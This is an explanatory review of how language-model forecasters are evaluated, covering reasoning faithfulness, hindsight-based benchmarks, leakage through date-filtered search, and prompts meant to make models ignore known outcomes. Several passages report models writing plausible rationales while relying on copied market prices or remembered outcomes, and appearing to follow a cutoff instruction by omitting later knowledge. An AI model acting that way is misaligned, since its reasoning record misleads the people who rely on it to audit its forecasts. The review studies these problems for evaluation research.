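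Murphy did not test whether the record is faithful, and better forecasts don't make it more so. A model could forecast well by copying the market price and then list respectable evidence on both sides. But one variant of the agent limits the sources of hidden influence by discarding earlier search results and reasoning. It keeps only the original prompt, the latest record and the newest result, so an article from the second search can affect the tenth step only through what the model wrote down. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the variant scored 2.4 points higher than the agent with full history (95% interval −0.2 to 4.4), so discarding the old text did not detectably lower the score.

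Even then, the article could still influence later forecasts through the probability alone. If a report on past strikes moved the Calder forecast from 55% to 70%, the record could include the 70% without mentioning the report. An experimenter could detect this by deleting the number from the record and asking the model to forecast again from the listed evidence. If the model forecast 70% again, the listed evidence would be enough to support that forecast, whereas a return to 55% would suggest that the deleted number reflected information missing from the list.

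## When a forecast is right, is it right for the right reasons?

The Brier score does not measure the quality of a model's reasons for its forecast. But if the Calder strike begins on 14 March, newspapers will by then have reported what led to it, so a researcher can compare those events with the ones the model relied on two weeks earlier. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this comparison, and it scores the forecast, its evidence and its reasoning separately.

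Every task is a backtest with a simulated forecast date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its resolution. The agent can search only stored articles from before that date. It submits an answer, its confidence and its sources. In some settings it must also draw a causal graph of dated events, with arrows from causes to effects. The outcome is enough to score the forecast, but scoring the sources and the graph requires a reference to compare them with.

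### Writing the reference after the event

After a question resolves, one language-model agent collects articles about the outcome and writes an account of what led to it. A second agent converts the account into a causal graph and gives each event two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how strongly the event influenced the outcome and one for the agent's confidence in that estimate. Chi and colleagues multiply the two ratings to rank the events. If the Calder ballot gets 0.8 for strength and 0.9 for confidence, its score is 0.72. The five highest-scoring events are the question's key events.

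A reference graph needs more than ten events, at least 20 supporting articles and a causal chain at least three steps long. If it falls short, the agent adds intermediate causes and tries again. These requirements produce detailed graphs but may also lead the agent to add causes that the articles barely support.

Chi and colleagues paid annotators to check 492 of the benchmark's 8,087 events. The annotators judged whether each event happened on the stated date, whether the cited article supported it, whether it was relevant to the outcome and whether it repeated another event. They accepted 336 events (68.3%), rejected 113 (23.0%) for factual errors and left 43 (8.7%) undecided. Of the rejected events, 60 had a source that didn't support them, 27 had the wrong date and 26 appeared to be fabricated.

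These groups account for all 492 events, so the annotators apparently rejected none as irrelevant or repeated. All the real events may have been relevant, or they may have seemed important because the annotators had just read the system's own account of the outcome. The audit also did not cover every causal link or strength estimate, and those estimates determine which five events count.

Chi and colleagues also checked the graphs against Polymarket prices. On 75.3% of 81 questions, the overall direction of the events matched that of the market price. Some agreement would be expected anyway, because the agent knew the outcome when it chose the events and market prices usually end up near the outcome. On the harder test of matching individual events to price movements, agreement was 59.7% over 278 checks.

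### Source precision and key-event recall

Source precision is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the reference set. The agent's sources include articles it opened but did not cite. If an agent forecasting the Calder strike uses four articles and three are in the reference set, its source precision is 75%. The fourth might be a good report on the ballot from another newspaper, but only exact matches count.

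An agent may be able to get a moderately high score by chance. The benchmark has 14,141 articles for 345 questions, or about 41 per question, and each reference graph needs at least 20. If 20 of a question's 41 articles were in the reference graph, an agent that picked articles at random would score about 49%. The true chance level depends on how the search works and how many articles the questions share, but Chi and colleagues don't appear to report it.

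Key-event recall is the share of the five key events that appear in the agent's graph. Two descriptions match only if their wording is similar and their dates are no more than seven days apart. Suppose the key events for the Calder strike are the ballot on 12 February, the withdrawal of a pay offer on 5 March, the mediator's resignation on 8 March, the formal strike notice on 10 March and the collapse of final talks on 13 March. An agent forecasting on 1 March includes only the ballot, so its key-event recall is 20%.

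### What search and graphs added

Chi and colleagues compared six models (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o) on 120 of the 345 questions. They left out a model's result if the question had opened before that model's knowledge cutoff, because a model that has memorized the outcome may also have memorized the events leading up to it. This left 525 results in each setting. The average Brier scores in the table weight each model's published score by its number of results.

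| What the agent could do | Correct answers | Brier score | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the question alone | 58.7% | 0.243 | – | – |
| Draw a causal graph, without search | 56.6% | 0.252 | – | 4.9% |
| Search dated articles | 68.8% | 0.205 | 62.9% | – |
| Search dated articles and draw a graph | 64.4% | 0.223 | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| The same, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 0.188 | 68.4% | 14.4% |

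Search improved accuracy by about ten points and doubled key-event recall, though only to about half an event per question. Accuracy fell for all six models when they drew a graph in addition to searching. Chi and colleagues suggest that a graph helps an agent identify causes, but the agent must still weigh them. Drawing the graph may also have taken effort away from the forecast, which would explain why accuracy fell rather than staying the same.

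### Did correct forecasts have better reasons?

If agents were right for the right reasons, their correct forecasts should have had better sources and graphs than their incorrect ones. They did, but the difference was usually small.

| Setting | Source precision, correct | Source precision, incorrect | Key-event recall, correct | Key-event recall, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph without search | – | – | 5.1% | 4.7% |
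| Dated search | 63.7% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Dated search and graph | 62.6% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, one day before resolution | 70.1% | 64.8% | 15.0% | 12.9% |

With dated search and a graph, correct forecasts recovered an average of 0.54 key events and incorrect ones 0.40, a difference of about one event for every seven forecasts. Source precision was 14.6 points higher for correct forecasts, but the gap varied by model. It was 29.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's precision was slightly higher when it was wrong.

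These gaps also don't show that better evidence caused the correct answers. When a question has plenty of clear news coverage, it is easier to answer, and there are more articles to find that will end up in the reference. An agent that submits no sources also scores zero for precision, so a few failed runs that ended in wrong answers could widen the gap.

Chi and colleagues conclude that agents can find relevant evidence but struggle to turn it into calibrated probabilities. They cite wrong answers with good sources, which are poor evidence for this because even a well-calibrated agent is often wrong. They also cite GPT-4o, which had the lowest accuracy of the six models when it searched and drew a graph at the usual date. One day before resolution, it nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro's key-event recall. This compares accuracy in one setting with recall in another. GPT-4o was 66.9% accurate one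 day before resolution and Gemini 3 Pro was 79.6% accurate, so the example still supports their conclusion, but less strongly.

The Brier scores support the conclusion better. Search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.4% to 59.3%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.258 to 0.273. Always stating 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The same search improved DeepSeek V4 Flash's Brier score, though, from 0.244 to 0.146.

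Across all six models, stated confidence did little to improve the Brier score. A forecaster who is right 74.7% of the time and states 0.747 confidence on every question gets a Brier score of 0.189. The agents scored 0.188 one day before resolution, when they were right 74.7% of the time. Either their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, or it did but was too poorly calibrated to help. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure includes questions about quantities and dates, which the Brier scores leave out.

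### Is hindsight a fair standard?

Four of the five key events in the Calder example happened after the forecast. A forecaster on 1 March might reasonably expect the talks to fail, but couldn't know that the mediator would resign on 8 March. If the employer had made a generous offer on 5 March and the union had accepted it, the key events might have been the new offer, the vote to accept it and three meetings in between. The same graph from 1 March would have scored zero. A sound argument for a 70% chance of a strike will score badly on this measure in most of the 30% of cases where no strike happens, because the causes it cites did not have the expected effect.

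Evidence for an event also need not be a cause of it. In the Calder example, the best reason to forecast 70% is that seven of ten past strike votes were followed by stoppages, but that record isn't one of the events that caused the strike. An agent that relies on base rates could therefore forecast well and score zero on key-event recall.

Unforeseeable events don't explain most of the low scores, though. Recall was only 14.4% even one day before resolution, when nearly all the key events should already have happened. It was about a third lower, at 9.8%, for forecasts made at the midpoint of the question's life. Strict matching explains some of the remaining shortfall. When Chi and colleagues used a method that recognises paraphrases, recall rose to 19.6% one day before resolution and 14.2% at the midpoint.

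The remaining misses could come from flaws in the reference. If key events contain errors as often as the audited events did, more than one in five is false, misdated or unsupported by its source. Even if every event is accurate, a single model chose which ones counted as key. To test how much that choice matters, two different models could write references for the same questions, and each reference could be scored against the other. If each recovered only 25% of the other's key events, even though both models had been given the outcome, 14.4% would be a respectable score for a forecaster.

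Key-event recall measures only one aspect of the accuracy of reasoning. Even a perfect score would be no evidence of faithfulness, because an agent could settle on a probability first and then fill its graph with plausible events.

### Do people recognise good forecasting rationales?

People can also judge reasoning by reading it, without needing a list of causes. The best evidence on how well this works comes from human forecasters, because tournaments have collected many thousands of rationales for forecasts whose outcomes are known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a geopolitical tournament from 2011 to 2015. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5 without seeing the probabilities.

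Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with how well the forecast did relative to the crowd. In a second dataset of 42,809 rationales, on questions that resolved in summer 2025, the correlation with accuracy was 0.19. Single outcomes are so noisy that no measure predicts them well. Even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at just 0.13 with the accuracy of an individual forecast. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged over at least ten rationales per person, the correlations between ratings and accuracy rose to 0.40 and 0.33. Ratings are therefore moderately useful for identifying good forecasters, but a poor guide to whether to trust a particular forecast.

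The raters seem to have been impressed by length. In the tournament, the square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its rating and at −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast in the same analysis. They often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings were more useful for spotting bad forecasts than good ones. Accuracy improved with the rating within the lowest-rated third of rationales, but not detectably within the other two thirds.

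Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in a sample from the website Good Judgment Open. The best wrote longer justifications, with an average of 69 words and punctuation marks against 47 for the worst. They also expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and focused more on the past. Programs given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time. However, the link between length and a forecaster's skill doesn't show that a forecast with a long rationale is more likely to be accurate.

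Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each rationale for 60 features, such as statistical reasoning and confirmation bias, and combined the scores into a measure of quality. On the 5,190 rated rationales, this measure correlated with accuracy at 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the human ratings. GPT-4o had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the probability as well as the rationale, and its training data may have included the outcomes of some of these old questions. On the questions from 2025, which resolved after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, the correlation was 0.16 for its measure and 0.19 for the human ratings.

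The "inside view", which means analysing the current situation without considering precedents, was associated with worse forecasting in people. Key-event recall gives agents credit for describing the current situation but none for considering precedents, so an agent trained to maximise it might learn the same habit.

### Rating the models' rationales

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asked people to rate 170 model-written reasoning traces from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, use of evidence, weighing of evidence, treatment of uncertainty and link between argument and probabilities. The raters didn't know which model had written a trace or how a language-model judge had scored it. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.42 points, which Yang and colleagues took as validation of the judge.

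The average difference between human and judge scores can be small even when they disagree about which traces are better. If nearly every trace deserves a score between 3 and 4, two raters could stay within half a point of each other without reading the traces. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), a judge's scores for 60 free-response answers differed from human scores by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 10. That is a smaller difference than the 0.42, relative to the length of the scale, but the correlation was only 0.34. Agreement may be better on narrower questions. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) collected yes/no verdicts on 60 explanations of how a piece of context affects a numerical forecast, and its judges agreed with the human majority with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84.

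None of these studies appears to report how well human ratings of a model's rationale predict the accuracy of that forecast, but Yang and colleagues give enough data to compare models roughly using the judge's scores.

| Model | Average reasoning score, from 1 to 5 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
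| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

One model ranked first on both measures and another ranked last on both, but among the other three, Gemini had the highest reasoning score and the worst Brier score. With only five models, this pattern could easily arise by chance. All the models could see market prices, and they forecast almost as well with prices alone as with prices and news, so their Brier scores may be weak evidence about their reasoning.

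When prompted, models can also produce the outward signs of good reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt for structured reasoning across 12 models and settings. It changed the Brier score by less than 0.02 in every case, and they concluded that it mainly produced a structured summary.

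## How does information from after the forecast date get through date-filtered search?

To backtest a forecaster that uses the web, researchers have to show it the web as it stood on the forecast date. The easiest way to attempt this is to ask an ordinary search engine for older pages. On Google, adding "before:2026-03-01" to a search for "Calder dockworkers strike" should limit the results to pages from before 1 March. If the strike began on 14 March, none of those pages could have reported it. Researchers still use this kind of filter. *TimeSeek* (2026), for example, uses one to keep ten models from seeing later information when they forecast prediction-market questions.

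### What the filter checks

According to Google's search help, Google's `before:` operator finds pages "last updated before a particular date". Google doesn't always know that date, so the filter can include pages that changed after the cutoff. Its guidance for website owners describes a page's date as its best estimate of when the page first appeared or last changed significantly. Google (2019) names two of the signals it uses, a prominent date on the page and a date the publisher supplies in the page's code, and warns that any signal can be wrong. Errors can occur because some sites provide no dates and others don't indicate that they have updated an older page, according to a post by Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025).

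The filter also affects only which links the search engine returns. An agent that follows a link gets today's version of the page, so a page that first appeared in 2017 may contain a sentence added last week.

### Four ways a page can leak

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found four ways that later information gets into filtered results. The simplest is that a page is updated after the cutoff date. One question, with a cutoff of 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017, but its maintainers had kept adding launches through 2023.

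For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article. Its main text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a box of related articles on the page included a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023. Websites often update these boxes automatically, so a page can reveal the answer even if nobody has edited the article.

Some researchers filter search results a second time by the date given on each page, but that date can be wrong. When El Lahib and colleagues ran a search for a question on whether another state would join NATO before 2024, they found a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. The page would have passed both the search's date filter and the second filter.

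A page can also leak the outcome through what it leaves out. One question from October 2021 was whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. Its web address places it in June 2025, so the page probably didn't exist at the cutoff. The timeline mentions no war, so a reader can infer that none happened. A model could use this inference but write only that the two countries had avoided open war for decades, in which case its trace would contain no fact from after the forecast date.

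### Old pages in a new order

Even an old, unedited and correctly dated page can leak information through its place in the results. Paleka and colleagues point out that a search restricted to 2022 still uses today's ranking algorithm, which may favour pages that later events made important. When they searched for "jan 6" with a 2020 date limit, the first result was misdated and contained later information. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works, and they attribute its ranking to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Similarly, a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

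These examples are suggestive, and Paleka and colleagues present the subtler ones as strong hypotheses. Congress already counted electoral votes on 6 January before 2021, so the Electoral College article was somewhat relevant to the query anyway. Their best evidence is a comparison of two searches. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned results about fighting in the Middle East, while a search for "June 18" with the same limit showed no such slant and didn't even return the Battle of Waterloo. Measuring the bias properly would require a record of what the same searches returned at the time.

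Suppose there are forty genuine articles about the Calder dispute from before 1 March and the agent sees only ten. If the strike went ahead, people may since have linked to the report on the ballot, so it now ranks first in the search results, where the report on mediation might have been if the talks had succeeded. Because of this ranking, the agent would see a selection of articles that favours the actual outcome, and nobody could detect this by checking the articles or the trace.

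Archiving old pages, as Chandak and colleagues did for their questions, keeps out later edits. But if a live search engine determines which archived pages to show, its ranking can still leak later information. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, note that the benchmark BTF-2 ranks its archived pages using live Google search, which its developers acknowledge could leak information.

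### How common are leaking pages?

El Lahib and colleagues searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, with each search cut off at the day the question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question. The date-filtered searches returned 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. About a third of the pages from each engine contained something from after the cutoff, though this can be something as trivial as a newer copyright notice.

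GPT-OSS-120B rated each page from 0 (no relevant information from after the forecast date) to 4 (reveals the answer). The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Severity | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1: on the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2: a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3: a major clue, or a decisive fact about part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
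| 4: the answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also labelled 134 of the pages. The judge's score matched theirs in 76.1% of cases, counting 0 and 1 as equal, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. This is good agreement for single pages, but the table uses the worst of about 100 pages for each question, so even a low error rate matters. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in 500, about 18% of questions with no revealing page would still appear to have one. At most 115 of the labelled pages were below level 4, too few to rule out such an error rate. The judge also had the answer, which makes hints easier to spot, but it received only excerpts from long pages and could have missed leaks in the rest.

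The table also overstates how often an agent would find the answer if it read only a few pages. In the questions that El Lahib and colleagues later used to test forecasts, an average of 2.6 pages per question revealed the answer. If that average held for the other questions with a revealing page, an agent that opened ten Google results at random would see a revealing page for about 10% of all questions, compared with the 41% in the table. The true figure is probably higher, because agents open the pages that look most relevant. Researchers can also look for leaks in the claims a model makes in its rationale, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) does.

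Leakage was less common for more recent cutoffs. On Google, the share of pages with any later information was about 46% for questions that opened in 2021 and 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. DuckDuckGo's share fell from 47.1% for 2021 to 27.7% for 2025. This may be because older pages have had longer to accumulate updates, although the questions also differed from year to year. Wang and colleagues' results fit this trend. They screened live search results for a cutoff of 1 July 2026, a few months before they published, and withheld 16.0% of the pages, including those whose timing was unclear.

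### What leaking pages do to the score

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues selected 93 yes/no questions that opened in 2025, after GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge cutoff. For each question, Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer. The model forecast each question with different sets of pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
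|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No information from after the cutoff | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Levels 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Level 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Strongly leaking pages cut the Brier score by more than half. With only the pages that revealed the answer, the median score corresponds to 88% confidence in the right outcome, but a minority of bad forecasts raised the mean to 0.129. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the extra pages at level 3 helped the model interpret the evidence. The prompt may also have confused the model by stating that the criteria for resolving the question "have not yet been satisfied", which a page reporting that the event had happened would contradict. The experiment may therefore understate how much such pages help.

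The drop from 0.244 to 0.108 doesn't measure how much leakage inflates a typical backtest, because the experiment left out the more than half of audited questions that had no answer-revealing page on Google. It also never gave the model clean and leaking pages together, as an ordinary search would. Because GPT-OSS-120B both judged the pages and made the forecasts, it may have misread some pages the same way twice. If it wrongly took an ambiguous page to confirm the true outcome, it would label the page a leak and then forecast well from it.

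### Does clean news help at all?

In the same experiment, clean pages improved the Brier score by only 0.002. Dated search helped Chi and colleagues' agents more, raising their accuracy by about ten points and improving their Brier scores by more than 0.002. The Brier scores matter here because accuracy can exaggerate a small change. Moving a forecast from 49% to 51% on an event that happens turns a wrong answer into a right one. Two other studies found gains between those of these two experiments.

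| Study | Source of news | Brier score without news | Brier score with news | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Lahib and colleagues | Google pages with no later information | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.002 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench | Live search by the agent | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.009 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, market questions only | Live search by the agent | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Wang and colleagues | Archive captured before the forecast date | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.024 |
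| Chi and colleagues | Stored articles, filtered by date | 0.243 | 0.205 | 0.038 |

The figures for Wang and colleagues are averages over eight models, converted from the Brier Index.

Chance could account for much of the contrast. El Lahib and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 0.002. If clean pages typically raised or lowered a question's score by 0.2, the 95% interval over 93 questions would extend about 0.04 in each direction, enough to include every improvement in the table.

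The choice of questions may also have hidden a benefit. The judge could give a page no more than a 3 if it only hinted at the outcome by not mentioning an event, so a page was more likely to reach level 4 if it reported something that happened. The 93 questions therefore probably include an unusually large share of events that occurred. The prompt encouraged the model to put extra weight on the status quo, which older news often supports too. Removing every page with later information could also have discarded useful evidence. If the best page on Calder was a local paper's running account of the dispute, an update in March would have caused its February entries to be removed too.

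When the forecast is made also matters. El Lahib and colleagues set the cutoff at a question's opening, whereas Chi and colleagues usually placed the forecast halfway to the resolution date. In a separate test, three of Chi and colleagues' models forecast in the first third of a question's life, using search and drawing a causal graph. Their accuracy was about 62% to 65%, compared with an average of 63% for the same models without search. Drawing the graph tends to lower accuracy, so search may still have helped a little, but most of its benefit seems to come later in a question's life.

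The way a model searches also makes a difference. El Lahib and colleagues prepared the evidence in advance, while Chi and colleagues' agents chose their own searches. In *AIA Forecaster*, fixed queries to the weaker of two search providers improved the score by 0.001, compared with 0.009 when the agent directed its own searches with the better provider. *AIA Forecaster* also attributes earlier null results partly to market prices in the prompt, which already summarise the news. Its own figures give this little support, since search improved the score on market questions by 0.031 without the price and 0.028 with it.

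Some models can't make much use of news. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, improved by about 0.002 with the archive, and GPT-OSS-120B improved by about the same amount with clean pages. The accuracy of Karkar and Chopra's four models almost didn't change with news, and Lu's small Qwen model got worse.

The gain Chi and colleagues report could also be overstated. Their forecasters may have searched a store that included the articles collected for the reference graphs after the questions resolved. If so, many of the older articles were there because they had turned out to matter, which would have much the same effect as a search ranking shaped by later events.

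Leakage may also account for some of *AIA Forecaster*'s improvement, since the report on that system estimates that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. *OracleProto* (2026) found a similar rate, 1.37%, after filtering. Even rates this low can affect many questions. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, only about 1% of Google pages seem to have revealed the answer, but they affected 41% of the questions.

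Wang and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much clean news improves forecasts, because a web crawler had collected their news archive before the forecast date and independently of the questions. All eight models scored better with the archive, but their results are not independent because they answered the same 287 questions. The average improvement was 0.024, compared with 0.136 from strongly leaking pages in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment. If pages like those reached a model on 18% of the questions in a backtest, they would improve its average score as much as the clean archive did.

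## Can a model set aside outcomes it learned in training?

An archive captured before the forecast date keeps later news out of the prompt, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so Chi and colleagues also exclude questions that opened before a model's knowledge cutoff.

Leaving out questions that resolved before a model's training cutoff shrinks the test set, most of all for the newest models, which have the latest cutoffs. A fair comparison of several models needs questions that resolved after all of their cutoffs. Researchers can instead train models only on older text, but this is very expensive at the size of the leading models. Telling an existing model to ignore everything after a certain date costs almost nothing, and if it worked, researchers could test any model on decades of resolved questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls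 this simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model whose training data ends before the event.

### Telling a model to forget

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B could follow instructions to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. When a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was US president at the cutoff, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, models told that their knowledge ended in 2018 tended to say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2021, even though the pandemic that delayed them from 2020 came after the cutoff.

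Forecasts are even harder because the model has no older answer to give, as it does for a question about the president. A model that learned about the Calder strike in training has to work out what probability it would have given without that information. It also has to ignore everything that followed from the strike, such as a new pay deal or a change of union leader.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that had models restate their cutoff in one sentence, recall relevant facts with their dates, or do both before answering. On the indirect questions, GPT-4o chose the right answer 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 66.4% with both additions. Telling it to think step by step lowered the figure to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. Even with the best prompt for each, the three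 models failed on 29% to 41% of these questions.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff up to nine years before the event. It correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both additions. But a model can pass this test by recognising a battle, recalling its date and answering "no" because the date is after the cutoff. In a forecast, that knowledge could still affect the probability the model gives.

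### Instructed ignorance in forecasts

To measure this, Li and colleagues compared forecasts on two groups of yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. They describe the first group as resolving before the earliest cutoff among their nine models (April 2024) and the second as resolving after the latest (January 2025). The groups contain up to 201 and 276 questions. These add up to 477, the total in the abstract, but the data section gives 470. Each model forecast the questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without written reasoning. If the instruction worked and the groups were equally difficult, a model given the instruction would score the same on both.

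The instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between the earlier and later questions. The published figures are consistent with average Brier scores of roughly 0.11 on the earlier questions without the instruction, 0.17 on the same questions with it, and 0.24 on the later questions. A researcher who relied on the instruction would have reported 0.17 for models that score about 0.24 when they can't know the outcome.

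Results varied greatly by subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap in business, leaving a difference of 0.010, but only 33% in politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events, such as elections, are more deeply encoded in a model and so harder to suppress. If the questions were spread evenly over the six subjects, each had only about 33 earlier questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

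Written reasoning didn't solve the problem. Without the instruction, it made forecasts worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models recall outcomes more readily when they answer immediately. With the instruction, written reasoning made little difference, and the remaining gap, averaged over the nine models, rose from 0.071 to 0.077.

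### Clean traces, informed forecasts

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the traces for internal contradictions and for references to anything a forecaster could have known only after the instructed date. They report results separately for the three models they class as trained to reason (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and for the six others.

| With the cutoff instruction | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
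|---|---|---|
| Traces free of later references | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Logically consistent traces | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Remaining gap, direct answers | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Remaining gap, written reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |

The reasoning models had cleaner traces and a larger gap. The difference in cleanliness is too small to mean much, because GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed on about two of the 36 traces that both checked. More importantly, the gap persisted even though almost every trace in both groups was clean.

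The few traces that referred to later events can't explain the 0.097 gap. If 1.2% of traces contained such references and each of those improved its forecast's Brier score from 0.24 to a perfect zero, the average would improve by only 0.003. The references could account for the whole gap only if GPT-4o had missed them in about 40% of the traces, which its agreement with the annotators makes very unlikely. So if the gap comes from remembered outcomes, most of their influence on the forecasts left no explicit reference in the text.

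A fairly small influence from remembered outcomes would be enough to explain the remaining gap. Moving a forecast from 60% to 70% in favour of what actually happened improves its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, a difference about the size of that gap. The same evidence can often support either number, so a trace that shows no sign of the outcome doesn't prove that the model forecast without knowledge of it. Checking the trace claim by claim can't prove this either, because it covers only the claims the model wrote down.

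A reader can conclude little from a single trace. In one printed example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. It cited a rough historical rate of 10% to 20% and forecast 4%. Li and colleagues think the model was probably rationalising an outcome it already knew. They may be right, but a forecaster in January 2023 could also have reached 4% by judging this war harder to stop than most.

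In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, because the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified the accession. Those votes took place in March 2023, so citing them broke the instruction. The trace was still probably faithful, since it disclosed the knowledge that settled the forecast. If the model had left out the votes and still answered 100%, the audit would have rated the trace as cleaner, but a reader would have known less about the forecast.

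A model told not to use later knowledge can appear to comply by not mentioning it. Li and colleagues found that reasoning traces showed fewer signs of leakage with this instruction than without it. Adding the instruction to a backtest may therefore remove the most visible signs of leakage while much of the leakage remains.

### Does training to reason make it worse?

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to write compliant arguments that lead to the answer they remember. Their comparison is weak evidence for this. It includes only three models labelled as reasoning models, and the labels are doubtful because OpenAI released both GPT-OSS models in the "non-reasoning" group as reasoning models. The three labelled as reasoning models may also simply remember more outcomes than a small model such as GPT-OSS-20B.

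*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* seems to find the opposite. On its indirect questions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72.3% of the time with one version of the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason, succeeded 15.2% of the time. But the test scores only the written answer. A model can reason its way to the answer that someone in 2018 would have expected the Olympics in 2020 and still retain what it learned about the postponement. Training to reason could therefore improve these answers while leaving the model's probabilities contaminated by known outcomes.

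### Were the later questions just harder?

The gap could also arise if the later questions were harder for everyone. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of about 0.13 for the models, but that seems to be their gap without the instruction. The 0.07 gap that remained with the instruction is a fairer comparison, and it is still about six times the human difference.

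However, the human scores do not account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. People forecast each question soon after it opened, whereas the models were instructed to forecast as if it were January 2023. Even a model that followed this instruction perfectly would probably forecast events in 2025 less accurately than events in 2023.

On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned the outcomes in training, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, could not. The models differ in other ways too, but DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage appeared only where it might have known the answers. On questions whose outcomes neither could have learned, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a common date,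 by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the gap comes from leakage, though some details are inconsistent or missing. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. If December is right, some of the questions may have resolved after the cutoff, and the comparison would understate the leakage. Questions from late 2024 also fall outside both groups that Li and colleagues define, and they don't say how many they used. If it was only a few dozen, much of the 0.068 difference could be due to chance. Testing all nine models for a jump at their own cutoffs would be much more convincing than testing two.

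### Removing questions the model may have seen

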